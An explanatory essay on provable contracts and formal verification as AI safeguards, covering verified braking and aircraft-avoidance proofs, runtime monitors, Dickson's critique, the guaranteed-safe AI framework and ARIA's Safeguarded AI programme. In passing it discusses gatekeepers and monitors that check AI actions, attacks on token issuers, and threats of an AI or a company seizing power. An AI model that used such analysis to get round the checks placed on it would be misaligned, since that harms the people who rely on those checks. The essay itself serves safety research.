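In a simple example, two AI companies can each either race or be careful. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other company does, so both race and end up with 1. If a contract automatically fines a company 2 for racing, a company facing a careful rival gets 2 by racing and 3 by being careful. Against a racing rival, it gets −1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Both companies are therefore careful. If the contract takes effect only when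 both sign, both have a reason to sign. An ordinary contract could do the same if a court enforced it, but rival governments often have no such court.

With more participants, it may be hard to get everyone to sign. Suppose each of ten countries can spend 1 on safety, which brings a benefit of 0.3 to every country. If all ten pay, each receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If only nine pay, the tenth receives 2.7 for free, so each country would prefer the others to sign without it. The nine could threaten to cancel the deal unless everyone joins, but cancelling would hurt them too, since each still has a net gain of 1.7 if they go ahead.

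A company that expects to win the race might not sign. Someone also has to measure and price the harm each participant does to others. Unbreakable agreements can also serve bad purposes, such as helping companies fix prices. Provable contracts could end dilemmas in which everyone wants the same deal and lacks only a way to enforce it, but they would not settle disputes about what the deal should be.

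### Who controls the rules

Whoever issues the tokens for AI chips could shut down every system that depends on them. Tegmark and Omohundro present this as a safety feature, but a government could also use it against its opponents, and a thief with the keys could hold much of the economy to ransom.

They warn that giving a small group of people too much power makes those people targets for an AGI, and they want precise conditions to replace personal discretion. For example, a meta-contract could oblige the issuer to send tokens to anyone who proves compliance with the safety rules. That would make political misuse harder, but the issuer would no longer have the discretion to shut down a system that obeyed every written rule and still turned out to be dangerous.

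The people who write precise conditions also gain power. Omohundro suggests that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could write security and correctness contracts for many users to share. Tegmark and Omohundro say the social design of contracts still needs an enormous amount of work. They also concede that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence can capture its national government. In that case provable contracts could make things worse, because the hardware would enforce the company's rules as strictly as any others.

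Attackers could also do harm without controlling the rules or forging anything. They could cut a hospital's pumps off from the issuer of their tokens, or keep the pumps busy with long, invalid proofs. Limiting proof length and the number of requests would help against the second attack. To defend against attacks on the whole network, Tegmark and Omohundro call for research that builds on John von Neumann's work on making reliable systems from unreliable parts. Von Neumann assumed that parts fail at random, as in the calculation about five token issuers, but an attacker would try to disable all five on the same day.

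## Whether a proof can cover the physical world

A painkiller pump only has to add up doses to enforce its dose limit. A controller meant to keep a car from crashing has to predict how the car will move, so a proof that it works needs a mathematical model of the brakes and the road. The proof holds for the real car only as far as the model matches the real brakes and road.

### A braking rule on a wet road

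Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a parked lorry. Every half-second, its controller either keeps the current speed until the next check or brakes until the car stops. In the model, braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second. If the controller keeps the current speed, the car travels 10 metres before the next check, and then needs another 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. The controller may therefore keep the current speed only if the lorry is at least 50 metres away.

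For any speed v, distance d and braking strength b, the rule lets the car keep going only if d ≥ 0.5v + v²/(2b). The proof uses an invariant, as proofs about program loops do. The invariant is that d is always at least v²/(2b), the distance the car needs to stop.

1. The invariant holds at the start, by assumption.
2. If the car keeps going, it covers at most 0.5v before the next check. The rule left room for exactly that, so the invariant still holds.
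3. If the car brakes, d shrinks by v metres per second. The stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate, so the invariant still holds.
4. As long as the car is moving, its stopping distance is above zero, so d is too. The car never runs into the lorry.

This covers every starting speed and every instant of the drive.

If rain halves the car's deceleration to 2.5 m/s², it needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres to stop. From 50 metres away, it hits the lorry at about 14 m/s (51 km/h). The proof is still valid, because it covers only the case where the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

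Engineers could assume a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² in the model instead, and the proof would then cover wet roads. But on ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would need 210 metres to stop. Each more cautious assumption makes the car less useful, and none of them covers brakes that fail completely.

### Proofs about aircraft, cars and robots

Engineers call a machine like this car a "hybrid system" because it combines step-by-step software decisions with continuous motion. Researchers have proved safety properties of much more complicated hybrid systems. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) reports proofs that car controllers avoid collisions on straight motorways with any number of cars and lanes. It also reports proofs that any number of aircraft stay safely apart in a roundabout manoeuvre, even if more aircraft appear during the manoeuvre.

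The best-known example is ACAS X, a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates a safety theorem from an earlier verification of it. The theorem assumes that the current advice is safe, meaning that the pilot could follow it indefinitely without needing new advice. Three things then happen, over and over:

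- The system either leaves its advice unchanged or issues new advice that is also safe.
- The pilot adjusts the aircraft's vertical speed.
- Both aircraft move.

However often this repeats, the aircraft never collide.

The models behind these theorems make assumptions about people, such as how quickly a pilot reacts. A pilot who should climb at 8 m/s but starts five seconds later than the model allows will be 40 metres too low. Researchers can weaken some of these assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game, so that the other aircraft can make its own decisions.

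### Monitors that check the model

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) acknowledges that a proof about a hybrid system makes the real machine safe only if the model is adequate. It recommends ModelPlex, which turns a verified model into a monitor that runs on the machine. The monitor sits between the controller and the brakes or motors. If the controller's decision doesn't comply with the model, the monitor blocks it and switches to a safe fallback.

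The monitor can also compare the model with the world. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes a monitor that takes two successive sensor readings and checks whether the change between them is possible under the model. If it isn't, the robot stops.

Stopping is a good fallback for a slow robot, but it would not save the car in the rain, because the car is already braking. A tenth of a second after braking starts, a monitor could detect that the car has slowed by only 0.25 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. By then the lorry is 38 metres away, and the car needs 78 metres to stop.

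*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains the difference between a bad decision and a wrong assumption about the road. A monitor can catch a bad decision before it reaches the brakes and so prevent harm. A wrong assumption shows up only in its physical effects, and the car may be able to recover only if it acted when the mismatch began. The car would need an earlier warning, such as a sensor's estimate of the road's grip before it has to brake hard.

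Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, also recommend monitors of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They point out that simply switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving would be dangerous, so a trustworthy backup has to bring the car to a safe stop.

### Dickson's five limitations

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long critique of the plans of Tegmark and Omohundro and of Dalrymple and colleagues. He thought they ignored practical limits that engineers had understood for decades, and he listed five:

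1. Proofs are about symbols, so they cannot guarantee what happens in the physical world.
2. The most worrying AI threats are too complex to model.
3. Nobody can collect enough data about the starting conditions.
4. AI will not help much with these problems until it is superintelligent, which is too late.
5. People cannot easily check that a proof describes the machine in front of them.

His main example for the first is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounted for roughly 20% of the total risk. On these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

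These figures are about accidents, however. A lander entering the Martian atmosphere faces no attacker looking for its weakest part, whereas an AI that attacks a machine over a network has to get through its software. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites a US military project called HACMS. In that project, verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board. Proofs about software can therefore remove much more of the risk from hackers than of the risk from bad weather.

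Dickson also argued that a proof that a drone can never cause harm would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, some would already exist. Omohundro replied that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to apply, but he expected both the need for them and the technology to change quickly. He also stressed that he and Tegmark want to design new systems that people can verify, rather than verify existing ones.

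### Known laws and impossible calculations

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro disagreed, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. These theories should hold at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, and chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

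Omohundro is probably right about the laws, but knowing them doesn't make the calculations possible. Writing down the exact quantum state of 300 two-state particles can take 2^300 numbers, far more than any computer could store. Engineers instead use approximate models of fluids, metals and circuits, and check the models by experiment. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could use the fundamental laws to work out how water freezes under high pressure without laboratory results to suggest which approximations to make.

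Dickson cites a 2022 University of Illinois simulation as evidence of how complex living things are. Researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of two billion atoms. They chose a "minimal" cell, much simpler than a human one, to make the simulation manageable. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do its damage.

David Manheim thought some of Dickson's criticism was reasonable but very uncharitable. He replied that the actual proposals involve narrower questions. Checking whether a customer has ordered smallpox doesn't require simulating a body. He pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens".

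### What a DNA synthesiser could prove

Manheim quoted the paper correctly, but Dickson was criticising claims that the papers do make. A much more ambitious passage in the paper Manheim quoted describes an AI that uses a model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify, for each DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. Tegmark and Omohundro went further still in their terrorism scenario, where design software refuses to produce anything that is not "provably safe for humans".

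A proof that a machine refuses listed sequences is an ordinary software proof. The specification might require the machine to reject an order if any stretch of 50 letters matches the genome of a listed pathogen. An order of 10,000 letters has 9,951 stretches of that length, and the program looks up each one. The proof needs no biology because it only involves comparing strings of letters.

Designers can strengthen the rule without losing the proof. DNA can encode most amino acids in several ways, so an enormous number of DNA sequences can encode a typical protein. A program that translates each order into protein before comparing it with the list treats all these sequences as the same. But it still cannot determine whether a new or altered protein is dangerous, because no list contains that information.

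Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, said in a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a genetic sequence harmless would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a perfect model of physics would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

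A machine could instead make only sequences on an approved list. It is easy to prove that a machine follows such a list, and the restriction would be much safer, but it would block most new research. The approval would also rest on people's experience with those sequences, since nobody can prove them harmless either.

### Missing data and unpredictable people

Dickson gives the brain as an example of missing data. In 2024 scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment about one-millionth the size of a human brain, and people had to correct errors in the map by hand. The data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes. A proof about how a chatbot's answer will affect its reader might need data of this kind.

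Many safety proofs need much less. The braking proof requires only a lower limit on how well the car brakes, not the position of every molecule in the tyres. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model includes a range of things a person might do, rather than a prediction of what they will do, and the proof has to cover the whole range.

This avoids having to model the human mind, but it can make a machine extremely cautious. The car needs 4.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s if it waits half a second before braking. A pedestrian who can run at 5 m/s could cover 22.5 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow down for almost anyone near the road. At 5 m/s it would stop in 1.5 seconds and would only need to account for people within 7.5 metres of its path. Designers often settle for a weaker guarantee, that the vehicle will be stationary in any collision.

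Dalrymple and colleagues would give a self-driving car a ranked set of rules for specified traffic scenarios and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. They also note that engineers can state the safety rule for the whole car, such as a minimum distance from people, so they don't have to define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. The proof still has to assume something about how often the cameras miss someone.

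The two sides disagree less about cars than the tone of the debate suggests. Dickson expects formal methods to make self-driving cars safer and save lives. He denies only that any car will come with a guarantee that it won't crash, and a proof limited to certain scenarios doesn't guarantee that.

### Help from AI before superintelligence

Dickson accepted that AI would help find proofs, but he thought modelling was the harder part and that AGI would not make it much easier. Experts had already put millions of hours into modelling physics and biology, and he saw AGI as roughly equivalent to adding more experts. He thought only superintelligence might make the difference, and that the danger would already have arrived by then.

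Results from 2026 have overturned part of this argument. Claude took weeks to write proofs about 123 software libraries, and no team of human experts had come close to verifying so much code. A large supply of fast, tireless experts can therefore transform a field without superintelligence. AI has also begun to write formal models of existing programs, though experts still guide some of that work.

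AI also progressed faster than some proponents expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had predicted. He cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for his programme because he expected ordinary models to gain many of the same abilities soon.

AI has changed Dickson's other premises much less. Researchers can model what a program does from its code alone, but they have to learn how a cell works by experiment, and even a very capable AI has to wait for cells to grow. AI can suggest better experiments and approximations, so models of biology may improve faster than Dickson expected, but no result so far resembles a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless.

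### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, but checking a proof about a machine also requires knowing that the machine matches its description. Dickson pointed out that a DNA synthesiser might contain a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see the computer it runs on. He concluded that such proofs would need intensive, continuous inspections, which AI companies would be unlikely to accept.

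Signed reports from secure chips can help show which program a computer is running, although attackers have forged them. They do not show whether a car's brakes have worn down. If wear reduces the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop instead of 50, and a proof that was accurate when the car was new no longer matches it.

Proponents have not solved this problem. Ammann lists as an open challenge how an outsider could know that a proof "actually pertains to the system in question". The need for inspections is not a fatal objection. Airlines already inspect aircraft throughout their working lives, and inspectors could use a proof to determine what to measure. In the braking example, they would have to confirm that the brakes still deliver 5 m/s². Inspecting for sabotage is much harder, because someone may have hidden the change.

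### Moving the problem into the model

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He thinks even a small language model has far too many weights for verification tools to handle. He also warns against simplifying the arithmetic by treating numbers as exact. Computers round numbers, and with ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0 instead of 1. A proof that ignores rounding may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

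Dalrymple and colleagues' approach doesn't depend on understanding the AI's weights, because the verifier can check the AI's output instead. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to convince him that the model of the world is accurate. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because anyone who reads the braking proof can see the figure of 5 m/s² and ask whether it holds in rain, whereas a car that learned to brake from examples has no such figure to check. But a stated assumption can still be false, and a model with thousands of assumptions may be as hard to review as the system it describes.

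Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people can stay safe by using AI only to build verified tools. He thinks conventional software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best. A tool also becomes an agent once someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends each answer to a robot. A provable contract on the robot would partly address this, but the contract's check would still need a model of what the robot's actions do.

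### From guarantees to bounds

Tegmark and Omohundro knew that physical models are approximations. One of their research challenges is to model a device such as a lock, a motor or a DNA synthesiser as approximately performing a computation, put a limit on the error, and work out how that error could affect the device's behaviour. They also want a formal way to measure how far people can trust sensors.

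For the car, suppose the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s, the distance reading by 1 metre, and the brakes may deliver as little as 4.5 m/s². In the worst case, the car is actually travelling at 20.5 m/s and needs about 57 metres to stop, and the lorry is 1 metre closer than the reading shows. A safe rule would therefore require a reading of 58 metres instead of 50. Such a proof holds for every error within these limits, but people still have to find the limits by measurement, and on a wet road the braking would fall below 4.5 m/s².

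Some errors have no firm limit, only a probability. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for proofs about probabilistic programs, which can represent uncertainty about things such as the weather. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues made this kind of reasoning central. They define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything relevant to safety. Where possible, it should err on the side of caution.
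- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It should reflect how much risk society will tolerate, ideally after public deliberation.
- **A verifier** shows how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation.

They also rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The right-hand column below applies their levels to a car.

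| Level | World model | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A network learns from videos when to brake |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A second network predicts how the car will move |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models that AI learned and people tested against their own | An AI writes equations for tyre grip, and engineers compare them with published ones |
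| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully checked | Engineers review every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | The braking equation has error limits derived from physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the property holds in every possible world | The program never commands the car to brake and accelerate at once |

Most completed software proofs resemble level 5, apart from their assumptions about the computer. The braking proof reaches level 3 at best. Dalrymple and colleagues expect real systems to mix levels, with strong models of sensors and weaker ones of people.

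Doubt about the model carries over to the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If a car takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps, and the chance of a failure could be as high as 3.5%. To get that below one in a million, ε would have to be about one in 36 billion.

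Engineers could in principle confirm such a small number for cars. They would need roughly 340 years of driving without a mismatch, because N trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/N. A fleet of 1,000 cars could complete that in four months. Nobody can run such a trial for new pandemics or for attempts by an AI to seize power. An adversary would also try to create situations where the model is wrong, so a value of ε measured in normal use could be far too low.

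Dalrymple and colleagues give another answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must be able to predict their results, so if AI is dangerous enough to worry about, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker only needs to predict that one plan will work. An AI's ability to predict also doesn't give people a model they can read.

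The framework still resolves part of the dispute, since Dickson objects to guarantees but not to rough estimates of failure rates. The history of bridges suggests how much imperfect models can improve safety. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can justify a useful estimate for the threats that worry people most.

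### The British programme

The largest test of the framework is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British research funding agency. Its original aim, in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in the physical economy under mathematical safety guarantees. Its organisers hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

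ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has since moved away from physical systems. It shifted £18 million from specialised AI to general tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a planned second round of funding for "cyber-physical" applications, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing projects will run to completion, including one on supply chains for medicines. Dalrymple became an adviser in 2026, and Ammann took over as director.

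Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Dalrymple added that projects in information technology produce results sooner. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall protecting connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. The programme's leaders do not say that proofs about physical systems have failed.

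The theoretical work still includes physical systems. One aim is to prove an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm, compared with doing nothing. Another is to have AI search for certificates, which are quantities whose behaviour guarantees safety. In the braking example, d − v²/(2b) is a certificate, because the car is safe as long as this quantity never falls below zero. For a power grid controlled by a neural network, nobody could find a certificate by hand, but an AI might, and a small program could then check it.

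ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many of these theory projects as active and others as closed, with new funding open for cybersecurity. Ammann plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
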